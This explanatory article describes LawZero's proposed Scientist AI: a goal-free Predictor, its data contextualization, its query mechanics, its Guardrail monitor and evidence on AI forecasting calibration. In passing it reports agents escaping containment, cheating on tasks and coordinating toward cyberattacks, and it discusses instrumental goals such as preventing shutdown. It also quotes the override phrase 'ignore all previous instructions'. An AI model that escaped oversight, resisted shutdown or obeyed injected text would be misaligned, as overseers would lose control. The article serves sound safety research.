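# Question-answering interfaces for Scientist AI, and who sets the research agenda

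## What Scientist AI is and why it is built to answer questions

Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that models the world, answers questions with probabilities, and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, conceived it. LawZero, the nonprofit research organisation he founded in Montréal in June 2025, is developing it. A user would give the system a statement and the facts to assume, and it would return the probability that the statement is true. For example, it might return 0.7 for the statement that a certain drug works against a certain lung disease. People choose the statements and decide how to use the answers.

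The leading AI companies are instead working towards systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such systems could escape human control once they surpass human abilities, and that society could have many of the benefits of AI without them. On this view, an AI that understands the world can generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them without wanting to change the world.

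### Agents, goals and research agendas

In decision theory, an agent is anything that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and chooses its actions to further those preferences. A goal is an outcome that the agent prefers to the alternatives and steers towards. Neither definition requires consciousness. A chess engine has the goal of winning in this sense, because it picks moves that make winning more likely. A research agenda is the set of questions that get attention and resources, and the order in which they get them. Every laboratory and funding body has one, even if nobody has written it down.

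Suppose a hospital tells an AI system to cure a disease. The system then decides which mechanism to study, which compounds to try, and when to abandon a line of work, so handing over the goal also hands over the research agenda. The instruction also has more than one reading, much as a law has loopholes, and a very capable system may follow its wording in a way that nobody intended. Some steps, such as acquiring more computing power or preventing one's own shutdown, help with almost any goal. Researchers call these instrumental goals, and they are one reason Bengio and his co-authors expect even innocent-sounding instructions to become dangerous as systems grow more capable.

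Now suppose the hospital asks a different system how likely it is that compound C blocks protein P. The system replies with a probability, perhaps 0.15. Nothing further happens until somebody decides whether 15% justifies a laboratory test, or asks about compound D instead. The hospital still sets the agenda, but it also does much of the work, since somebody has to think of C and P, and there may be millions of candidate compounds.

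### From oracles to Scientist AI

The idea of confining a powerful AI to answering questions is older than LawZero. In 2012 the philosophers Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking Inside the Box*, a study of what they called oracle AI, which acts in the world only by answering questions. After reviewing the available ways of controlling an oracle, they concluded that it might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. The danger is that an oracle may have goals like any other agent, and would then use its answers to pursue them.

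In the same year, Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different idea in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. He distinguished an agent, which calculates which action would score best on some measure and then performs it, from a "tool AI", which makes the same calculation but only displays the result. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to a driver who is free to ignore it. The safeguard is the user's judgement, which works well for a driving route but less well for a plan too complicated for the user to check.

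In an open letter of October 2026 to researchers at AI companies, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down his colleagues' warnings, and that he could no longer do so after the release of ChatGPT. In May 2023 he published a blog post, "AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?", which proposed systems modelled on an ideal scientist that would build theories and answer questions but never act autonomously. The February 2025 paper developed this proposal into a research plan with two components: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that answers questions from those theories. Both would explicitly track uncertainty. LawZero opened in June 2025.

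*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a formal safety paper, followed in mid-2026. It focuses on the Predictor, the trained core that takes in a statement and a context and returns a probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that, under stated assumptions, training is very unlikely to yield a Predictor that is dangerous because of hidden goals. They say that older research on oracles tried to contain a finished superintelligence, while LawZero aims to train the system itself so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all.

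This approach relies on training rather than containment for safety. If the training works as its designers hope, the AI will not need to be contained. Otherwise, LawZero will have something close to the 2012 oracle and will have to rely on whatever checks its answers go through before people read them.

### Agency in three parts

Saying that a system has "no goals" requires explaining what it means to have goals. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

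Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that brings them about. A chess engine prefers winning. A classifier trained only to fit its observations has no preference, but a programmer who doubles the weight on one class gives it one. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning, and how efficiently a system acquires and uses them.

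On this account, a system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on intelligence, affordances (means of acting) and goals, and taking away any one of these should remove much of the danger. A highly intelligent system with goals cannot affect anything if it has no means of acting. If it can act but has no preferences, it has no reason to act in one direction over another. LawZero keeps the intelligence, restricts the affordances and tries to leave out the goals.

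Of the two restrictions, the lack of goals has to provide most of the safety. However few other affordances the system has, its answers are themselves an affordance, because people act on them, and the more people trust the system, the more effect its answers can have. The formal paper therefore counts releasing an answer as an action that needs checking for harm like any other.

The question-and-answer format is therefore little protection on its own. Millions of people already use chatbots this way, and a chatbot with no tools can only reply. Fornasiere and his co-authors grant that a language model that only captures the statistics of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. But instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or a surrounding program can easily make it goal-directed. The formal paper traces the problem to two steps in the usual training. The model first learns to imitate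 text that people wrote for their own purposes, to persuade or to sell. Developers then reward it for answers that human evaluators like. Neither step tests whether an answer is true. The result may be what Bengio and colleagues call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified.

Flattery of users is a mild and familiar symptom, but worse ones appeared in 2026. Bengio's post from that September, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes AI agents that escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and that coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyberattacks. These agents had tools, so the incidents are better evidence of where the companies are heading than of what a chatbot that can only reply would do. LawZero sees them as a reason to change the training as well as the interface. It plans to train the Predictor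 on records of who said what, and never to reward it for the effects of its answers.

### Three intended uses

The first use is scientific research. Fornasiere and his co-authors give sample questions, such as whether a drug will treat a lung disease or whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions. Human scientists would supply the hypotheses, or pick them from a list the system generated, and the Predictor would identify which ones are worth investigating. LawZero expects gains in fields from medicine to AI safety.

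The second use is as a check on other AI systems, and it will probably arrive first. When an agent proposes an action, the Predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and ordinary program code blocks the action if the probability is too high. LawZero calls the Predictor in this role Guardrail. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* describes this as Scientist AI's first use and includes Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems it would monitor. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said that a guardrail AI must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If he is right, a monitor for frontier agents has to keep up with their capabilities, while an assistant for chemists could be useful at a modest scale.

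Descriptions of the third use have changed over time. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues described a research tool that would help people build even smarter AIs more safely, because they considered it particularly dangerous to leave this work to agents. By mid-2026, Scientist AI was also being described as a base for safer agents, in which separate, auditable code acts and consults the Predictor along the way. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the formal paper, calls such agentic extensions a direction of current research and states that the safety argument does not by itself cover them. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse by people or one-off honest mistakes.

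The first use is in some tension with the third, because the first has a person between one question and the next, while the third may have a program there.

### What exists at the end of 2026

LawZero started with about US$30 million from philanthropic donors. (Be Giant reports the figure as $40 million, which is about the same if it is in Canadian dollars.) LawZero (2025) reported a grant from the Gates Foundation in August 2025. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) described as essential to training and evaluating the core components at scale. LawZero launched with more than a dozen researchers, and by February 2026 it had about 30 employees and planned to pass 100. It has also produced several papers.

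On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a much larger sum of up to C$300 million. Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million, according to the Polish TVN24 news report *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to spend the money on a larger research team, an office in Berlin and a dedicated computing facility in Canada (LawZero, 2026).

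According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Canada and Germany have now promised it several times what its founding donors gave, and their ministers spoke of technological sovereignty as well as safety at the announcement. This isn't evidence of interference, but it does mean that LawZero's funders have an interest in which questions it studies.

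LawZero does not appear to have released a Predictor, so claims about how Scientist AI behaves are, for now, claims about a design. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page offered papers but no model. One of those papers reports experiments on existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activations while the models processed a text, and found that the models could tell which sentence had been disturbed. This is relevant to whether a model might notice that it is in training, but it does not test Scientist AI. The formal paper lists what rewriting the training data must achieve and leaves the finished algorithm for later. Fornasiere and his co-authors say the work is under way, with each component being tested at increasing scale, and Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

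The design raises two questions about control. The first is whether people stay in charge by asking the questions. Fornasiere and his co-authors want people to choose what to ask. They write that human science takes its direction from the questions that matter to human lives, and they regard this partiality as a condition of responsibility. Yet people can choose only among the questions they think of, and they will tend to pursue the ones whose answers look promising. The system has a part in that choice because it supplies the answers and may also supply ideas for questions.

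Users may also ask Scientist AI which questions to investigate. On its own, the system is supposed to have no preference. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, it would average over both without seeking an experiment to decide between them. But the same overview adds a second component, a hypothesis generator, and lists asking insightful questions among the abilities that scientific inquiry requires and that the Predictor lacks on its own. The 2025 paper goes further and promises to turn probabilistic predictions into experimental design. A chemist with access to such a system will sooner or later ask it which experiment to run next, and if the laboratory routinely follows its answers, they will set the laboratory's research agenda.

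## How a question is put and how a probability comes back

In their formal paper, Bengio and colleagues set out what has to happen between a chemist's question and the probability that comes back.

### Statements that can be true or false

The system works with a huge collection of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code. Each statement has a variable that equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A valid statement describes a definite property of the world, so it is either true or false even if nobody knows which. The paper's example is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", which nobody can check until that date. LawZero's plain-language explanation of the design, *The Case for Scientist AI*, uses nearly the same sentence and gives 0.05 as a hypothetical output.

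"Hello!" is an invalid statement because a greeting is not a claim. "Red is the best color" is also invalid because it expresses a taste, though it has the grammar of a claim. Adding context makes both valid, since "Yoshua uttered Hello!" and "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" are each either true or false.

The repaired statement is about Yoshua, though, so a high probability for it gives no information about red. Moral claims raise the same difficulty. Everyone can agree that a named person said "torture is wrong", even if they disagree about whether moral claims can be true. If moral claims can be true, Bengio and colleagues still offer no guarantee that the Predictor would find the moral truth. So a ministry deciding whether it should fund a vaccine has to ask a factual question, such as whether the vaccine would prevent at least a thousand deaths a year, and judge for itself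 whether the answer justifies the funding.

A valid statement can still be vague. A statement about rain, for example, may not specify whether freezing drizzle counts. The design requires the Predictor to keep the intended reading among those it considers and to express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty, so that it does not confidently adopt a misreading. This is sensible, but it gives the user one number for two kinds of doubt. An answer of 0.5 may mean that rain is as likely as not, or that the statement is true on one reading and false on another. Careful users will therefore write their definitions into the statement.

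### Keeping claims apart from facts

The Predictor needs training data to judge statements, but most available text consists of assertions by people, some of whom are wrong or lying. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites raw text so that every record in the dataset is true. Bengio called it the "truthification pipeline" in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the research programme.

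Each record gets one of two labels. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source said something, along with the place and date.

The paper illustrates the difference with the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ claims that the Earth is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², which would press people to the ground about as hard as gravity does. An ordinary language model would learn to imitate this sentence like any other text. Contextualization turns it into a record that the Society's FAQ made the claim in 2025, which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. The claim itself becomes a latent variable, a statement whose truth nobody has observed and which the Predictor has to infer. The Predictor should give it a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the data. "The Earth orbits the Sun",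 by contrast, is entered as a fact. The details about sources also let the Predictor give less weight to unreliable sources.

When there is doubt about whether to label a statement as factual or as a communication act, the pipeline is supposed to choose the communication act. Even published scientific theories are supposed to be recorded as things scientists said, so that the Predictor can weigh them against rival theories. But the boundary between the two labels is not always clear. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as a factual statement, although it is a conclusion from many studies rather than a direct measurement. Under the formal paper, the pipeline's designers can assign a factual meaning to some scientific statements.

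Choosing which records count as factual gives the designers more influence than it may seem to. The Predictor's target treats every factual record as certain, so no other evidence can lower that record's probability. Few people will mind if the harms of smoking are treated as certain. But if the designers gave current advice on diet the same status, a nutritionist who asked about that advice would get a probability near 1 because of the designers' decision. A record wrongly labelled as factual does damage in the same way, so Bengio and colleagues call for checks on data quality and more caution in safety-critical uses.

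Documents the system looks up while answering a question must go through contextualization too. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the Predictor receives the fact that somebody wrote them. LawZero expects familiar tricks of this kind to become much less effective, but says this needs more study. An attacker could still target the contextualization software itself.

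### From a query to a probability

A query is a pair (x, y). The context, x, is whatever the answer should take for granted, and y is the statement being asked about. For the Montreal forecast, x might be "A warm front reaches Quebec on December 31st, 2029", and y is the statement about rain.

The answer can depend heavily on how the context is worded. If the chemist writes in x that compound D passed a safety trial, the answer assumes that it did. If she writes that the manufacturer reported a pass, the Predictor has to allow for the report being wrong. The two probabilities might be quite different, and both could be correct, because they answer different questions. Contextualization protects the training data from unsupported claims, but a user can still assume one when writing x.

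A context can also describe an action. People who take vitamin pills may live longer because healthier people buy them, in which case giving everyone pills would achieve little. The paper therefore uses do(…), a notation from causal statistics, to mark something as brought about rather than observed. The notation is needed mainly for queries about the effects of the system's own answers.

The correct answer to a query depends on two further ingredients. One is the prior, written P_0, which assigns starting probabilities to theories before any data come in. A theory here is a causal model, a description of what depends on what, and the prior favours those with short descriptions. The other ingredient is D_n, the dataset of n contextualized records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, raises the probability of theories that made the records likely and lowers that of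 theories that made them unlikely. The result is the posterior:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

The vertical bar means "given". The posterior probability of y given x is the probability that the prior assigns to y, assuming both x and everything in the dataset. The posterior averages over theories, so if two equally probable theories put the chance of rain at 0.9 and 0.1, the answer is 0.5.

The formula is undefined if x contradicts the data, because calculating a conditional probability means dividing by the probability of the condition, which is then zero. In the 2025 research plan, Bengio and colleagues treat this as a safety problem, because any number would then satisfy the training objective and a hidden influence could choose among them. They want such questions excluded, so a user cannot simply assume the opposite of something the designers have recorded as a fact.

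No computer can work out the posterior exactly. The 2025 paper uses wet grass to explain why. Estimating how likely the grass is to be wet if it has rained is fairly easy. Estimating how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet is harder, because one has to consider snow, sleet, a sprinkler and every combination of these. Real questions have vastly more unstated possibilities. LawZero therefore plans to train a neural network, the Predictor, to approximate the posterior. Its estimate is Q(y | x), a number strictly between 0 and 1.

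An answer can thus be wrong for two reasons. Q may miss the posterior because training used too little computing power, or the posterior may itself mislead because the data were thin or the prior was poor. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if it aims only at the posterior, so an honest answer may be false. Only measurements can show how well calibrated the answers are, meaning how closely their probabilities match real frequencies.

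#### No memory between queries

The Predictor is stateless, meaning its output depends only on the current x and y. If the chemist asks ten questions about compound C and then one about compound D, the first ten don't affect the last answer. To ask a follow-up such as "And in children?", she, or a program acting for her, has to restate the whole query. Information that arrived after training also has to go into x or be added to the next dataset.

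Statelessness is inconvenient, but it has a safety purpose. A stateless Predictor has nowhere to store a plan for a scheme that unfolds over many answers. The program code around it, which LawZero calls the Scaffold, can still store past queries and include them in the context of new ones. Statelessness therefore moves the system's memory out of the neural network and into code that people can read. How much this protects people depends on what that code passes to the Predictor.

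#### Probabilities of words and probabilities of facts

Large language models also produce probabilities. Given the beginning of a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model trained on enough Flat Earth pages may assign a high probability to "upward" after "The Earth is constantly accelerating". That probability measures how likely the word is to come next in the text, not how likely the claim is to be true.

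A language model has to divide its probability among the many ways to write that it will rain, but the Predictor should give about the same number to every accurate paraphrase, since they are all true under the same conditions. In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues also point out that one can find the probability of a chain of claims by multiplying the probability of each, given that the previous ones are true. The probabilities of the words expressing those claims would not give this result.

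Yet the Predictor could in principle do a language model's job. In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues form a statement for each possible next token, such as "upward", saying that the continuation of a given text begins with that token. The probabilities of these statements together give an ordinary next-token prediction. Bengio and colleagues argue from this that the design loses no expressive power, but leave open whether current training methods would achieve this in practice. If they do, a program could have the Predictor write text one token at a time. The restriction to single probabilities would then hold only as long as the Scaffold enforces it.

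### Two routes to an answer

The quicker method is a direct estimate, in which the neural network processes the query once and outputs a probability. Bengio and his co-authors compare this with System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Like human intuition, it can be inconsistent, and it is least reliable on unfamiliar questions.

The slower route adds a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements that bear on the query, and the Predictor gives each one a probability. The paper gives the example of a mathematician who may doubt a conjecture on its own but be fairly confident after reading an outline of a proof. Current "reasoning" models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, but in free text, whereas the Explainer's steps must be statements that are true or false so that each can have a probability.

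Suppose the hospital from the earlier example has moved on to compound D. It asks about y, "Compound D improves breathing in patients with this lung disease", and x describes the patients and the dose. All numbers in what follows are invented. The Explainer proposes two intermediate statements:

- Compound D blocks protein P in the lungs.
- Protein P drives the scarring in this disease.

The Predictor gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.5, whether or not the first is true. The two can be true or false in four combinations, and the Predictor estimates the chance that D works in each.

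| D blocks P | P drives the scarring | Probability of this situation | Chance that D works in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.27, which is the averaged answer.

With two intermediate statements it is easy to go through every situation. Twenty would produce more than a million, so the system takes random samples instead. It draws "true" or "false" for each intermediate statement according to the Predictor's probabilities, asks how likely y is in that situation, and repeats. The answer is the average over K draws:

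Q(y | x) ≈ (1/K) × the sum of Q(y | x, z_k) for k = 1 to K

Here z_k is the situation in draw k. This is a Monte Carlo average, a standard way of estimating a sum that is too long to calculate. The estimate has some random error. If ten draws gave the four situations in the table 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, the estimate would be 0.335 instead of 0.27. More draws would usually bring it closer to 0.27.

With a perfect Predictor, the Explainer's choice of intermediate statements would not change the answer, because averaging over any set of them gives the same total as long as all the probabilities are consistent with one another. A real Predictor will be better at some judgements than at others, so a good choice of steps improves the answer and a poor one may make it worse. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a device for saving computation and say that it does not determine what is true.

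The choice has a second effect, which even a perfect Predictor would not remove. The system can return the intermediate statements with the probability, as an explanation, and people will act on them. In the example, the hospital learns that D's chances depend on whether protein P drives the scarring. If a laboratory showed that it does, the probability that D works would rise to 0.46, and if it showed the opposite, the probability would fall to 0.08. That experiment looks worth running. If the Explainer had instead proposed statements about whether D reaches the lungs, a perfect Predictor would have given the same probability, but the hospital might have been just as interested in a different experiment.

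### Fields made almost entirely of claims

Users are supposed to ask in factual syntax, the form reserved for statements about the world itself, such as whether a drug works rather than whether somebody said it does. But in many fields, nearly all the training data would be communication acts. Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that the Predictor may never learn to handle factual questions in those fields. It might come to treat "X is true" as meaning roughly "people in this field accept X", because both readings fit the same records within the field. The user would then get an estimate of how widely X is accepted, labelled as the probability that X is true.

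They first reply that the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever the data contains a record of somebody claiming X. Training therefore adjusts the probability of X itself, even in a field where X is never recorded as a fact. The dataset will also contain some direct evidence, such as measurements from medical studies and replicated experiments.

The reply also relies on the prior's preference for short theories. If a compound really has a certain property, that one fact explains why chemists in different countries, writing in different languages, all report it. Without the fact, each report needs its own explanation, so theories that include it should be shorter and get a higher probability. A distorted reading of "X is true" should also be hard to sustain, because it has to fit with paraphrases, translations and everything that X implies or contradicts.

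In 1975 most doctors believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Their agreement would have had a very simple explanation if the belief were true, but it could be explained just as simply by the fact that they had all learned it from the same textbooks. In the early 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren found a bacterium in patients' stomachs that turned out to cause most ulcers not caused by painkillers. Researchers needed biopsies and cultures to tell the two explanations apart, because no amount of reading would have been enough.

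So the reply is fairly convincing where the data include measurements that claims can be connected to. It is weaker for questions such as why a government went to war, where the Predictor would have little beyond what people said and a general understanding of why people say things. The right output for such questions may often be a middling probability or no probability at all, and the formal paper calls for this when the evidence only weakly determines a statement's meaning. The paper presents the reply as a set of premises that still need testing. It suggests testing the Predictor with pairs of queries that differ only in whether they concern a fact or a claim, and checking that its answers stay consistent under translation and across contradictory statements.

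### Open questions need a list

"What causes this disease?" is neither true nor false, so it cannot go to the Predictor as it stands. Somebody has to turn it into candidate statements, such as "A virus causes this disease" and "Dust causes this disease", and submit them one by one.

The wording of the candidate answers determines what a user can learn from their probabilities. Suppose a hospital in 1975 gives a Predictor three statements, each naming a different main cause of most stomach ulcers, and gets back probabilities of 0.30 for stress, 0.25 for excess acid and 0.10 for diet (the numbers are invented). Only one thing can be the main cause of most ulcers, so the probabilities can be added. They come to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 for something not on the list. The hospital learns that its list may be missing the main cause, but not what that cause is. If it had asked only whether each was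 *a* cause, all three statements could have been true together, and the hospital could not have learned from the sum whether anything was missing.

The hospital could also start with a broad question, such as whether an infection causes most ulcers, and then ask about bacteria and viruses separately if the probability seemed worth pursuing. Broad categories include possibilities that a list of specific causes leaves out, but somebody in 1975 would still have had to think of asking about infection.

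A machine could write the list instead. The 2025 design includes a world model that generates theories, but Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss good ones. They compare the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter. The searcher can follow the slope and guess from the land already explored, but would have to visit every spot to be sure of finding every peak. Their partial remedy is to give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it at least doesn't leave out a known idea. This might have worked for ulcers, because a few older papers had reported bacteria in human stomachs, though hardly anyone was following them up.

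Machine-made lists are also biased, in their case toward probable answers. The 2025 paper suggests generating answers in proportion to their probability. A candidate with a probability of 1 in 200 would then appear about once in 200 draws, so a list of ten would usually omit it. This suits a doctor who wants the most likely diagnosis, but a researcher looking for a neglected idea would have to know to ask for a different kind of list. Whoever or whatever writes the list decides which answers the Predictor gives a probability to.

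### Where the queries come from

After the hospital submits its question about compound D, most of the remaining queries come from inside the system. The Predictor evaluates seven to fill in the table above: one for the first intermediate statement, two for the second (with the first true and with it false), and four for the chance that D works in each situation. Before the system releases the answer, the Guardrail adds two more, bringing the total to nine, to compare the chance of a named harm if the answer is released with the chance if nothing is.

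| Source of the queries | What they are about | When | Who or what sets the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The statement y, given the context x | In use | The person asking, or whoever wrote the list of candidates |
| Explainer | Intermediate statements that bear on y | In training and in use | A trained model |
| Guardrail | The chance of a named harm, with and without the answer | Before release | Program code, applied to a harm that the designers specified |
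| Training queries | A broad mix of statements, with a guaranteed share about safety | In training | The designers, who set the mix |

While the system is in use, people pose only the outermost question. The designers make their choices earlier, when they set how often each kind of query appears in training. The formal paper requires them to reserve a minimum share for queries about harm but otherwise leaves them considerable freedom.

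The freedom to choose the mix of training queries affects every later user. Training minimises the Predictor's average error over that mix, so errors on rare kinds of query add little to the average. If the mix is rich in oncology and poor in tropical medicine, a question about a parasite will get a number with as many decimal places as a question about a tumour, but it will probably be less accurate.

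## How far the probabilities can be trusted

A probability of 0.7 is more useful than a "yes" because the person asking can weigh it against what is at stake. Suppose a trial of compound D costs the hospital $100,000 and a working drug would be worth $1 million to it. The trial is worth running if the probability that D works is above 0.1, so the 0.27 from the earlier example is enough. A patient who would have to give up a treatment that already helps her might want 0.9. If the system answered only "yes" or "no", its designers would have to choose one cut-off for both the hospital and the patient, and would be making part of each decision for them.

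All of this depends on the probabilities being accurate. Li, Li and Cong (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* that people tend to trust precise-looking probabilities more than the systems behind them justify.

### Calibration and informativeness

A calibrated system can still be useless for deciding what to test. Suppose a hospital has 100 candidate compounds, of which 10 work. A system that answers 0.10 for every compound, which is the base rate (the overall frequency of success), is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the hospital no reason to test one before another. A more informative system might give 0.40 to 20 of the compounds, 8 of which work, and 0.025 to the other 80, 2 of which work. It is also perfectly calibrated, and the hospital can find 8 of the 10 working compounds by testing just the first 20.

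The Brier score, the usual measure of such forecasts, reflects both properties. For one question it is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Forecasters average the score over many questions, and a lower average is better. Always answering 0.5 gives 0.25. In the example, the system that repeats the base rate scores 0.09 and the more informative one scores 0.0675.

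The score also gives a forecaster no reason to exaggerate. If she believes the probability is b but reports p, the score she expects is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

Only (p − b)² depends on her report, and it is smallest when p = b. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. If she believes 0.7, she expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 0.7 and 0.30 for rounding up to 1. The argument assumes that her report cannot affect the outcome.

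### Epistemic caution

In the formal paper, Bengio and colleagues are particularly concerned about confident falsehoods. They call a Predictor epistemically cautious if unjustified confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. For a given tolerance ρ, an answer is unjustifiably confident if it lies within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the true posterior is more than ρ away from that same end. At ρ = 0.1, this means answering above 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.90, or below 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.10. An answer of 0.97 is acceptable if the posterior is 0.92.

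Unjustified doubt doesn't count as a failure of caution. A Predictor that answered 0.5 to everything would be perfectly cautious at every ρ, so the paper's definition of an accurate Predictor also requires its answers to approach the posterior.

The proof that the Predictor will be cautious is short and depends mostly on the paper's assumption that gaps of any fixed size between the answer and the posterior become rare with enough training. Every failure at ρ = 0.1 involves a gap of more than 0.05, so under this assumption such failures become rare too. The assumption will be hard to test outside small artificial problems, because nobody can calculate the posterior for real questions.

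"Rare" here means rare among the questions people ask. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some queries, and they compare this to an established theory that fails when experiments reach untested conditions. This limitation matters for a research tool because researchers look for such conditions.

The caution result holds in the limit as computation grows without bound, and the wider accuracy results also need data to grow without bound. The paper leaves it to later work to estimate how far a real Predictor would be from the posterior after a given amount of training. With such an estimate, users could allow for the error. If it were at most 0.03, for example, an answer below 0.07 would mean that the posterior was below 0.10.

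The posterior can also be wrong about the world. When most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and acid, a posterior based on their writings might have assigned a probability of 0.92 to stress being a cause. A Predictor that answered 0.96 would have met the definition of caution at ρ = 0.1 but still been badly wrong.

### How well current AI systems forecast

LawZero has not released a Predictor to score, so the nearest evidence comes from large language models. They differ from the Predictor because their developers trained them in the usual way, without contextualized data, but their scores show how well a machine can currently turn written evidence into probabilities.

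Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events, and did not let them search for information. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, where lower is better. Answering every question with the base rate would have scored about 0.216, and the smallest model, Qwen 7B, scored 0.234. Some of these questions resolved before the training data of the newest models ended, so even Claude's small lead over the base rate may overstate how well it forecasts.

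The researchers also split Claude Opus's score into its parts. Miscalibration added only 0.012, so perfect calibration would have helped little. The main weakness was that the model's answers did not distinguish well between events that happened and events that didn't.

In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) tested eight newer models on 287 questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, on subjects from finance to health. The models could search, but only through material that appeared to predate that day. The best, GPT-6 Astra, had a squared error about 31% lower than always answering 0.5 would give. Claude Opus 5.5 was almost as accurate, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for Astra, a difference that a user comparing only their accuracy would have missed.

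On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 0.5, with or without search. In one case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's box office opening, and searching led the models to the same mistake. Contextualization would label those forecasts as claims, but it could not supply unpublished evidence.

#### Comparisons with human forecasters

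ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. According to Epoch AI, it uses questions whose outcomes are still unknown, some taken from prediction markets and others generated from databases. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 the difference between the leading AI entries and the median superforecast was no longer statistically significant.

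Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AI systems took first, second and fifth place on 5 September 2026 among hundreds of entrants in a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Its author works with one of the competing AI companies.

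Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also questions the claim of parity, objecting that the human scores all come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The Institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

ForecastBench also gives entrants the current market price on its market questions, so an entrant can do well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that none of 527 entrants had beaten that price by August 2026, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. Wang and colleagues tried to keep market prices from their models, and the leading ones still matched the market on a small sample of 54 questions. This suggests that the best models can do as well as the market from public evidence.

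The best AI systems therefore now seem to be about as good as the best people at questions of this kind. But questions in forecasting tests must have clear answers that arrive soon, and many are about events in the news. A question about an untested compound may have no clear answer soon and no news coverage.

### What training does to confidence

Training can also damage calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), where they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked the information it needed. One version of the model earned a point for each correct answer. Another earned the same point minus a Brier penalty on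 its stated confidence.

The researchers then tested both versions on questions of the same kind and on six other datasets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind | Calibration error, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
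| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

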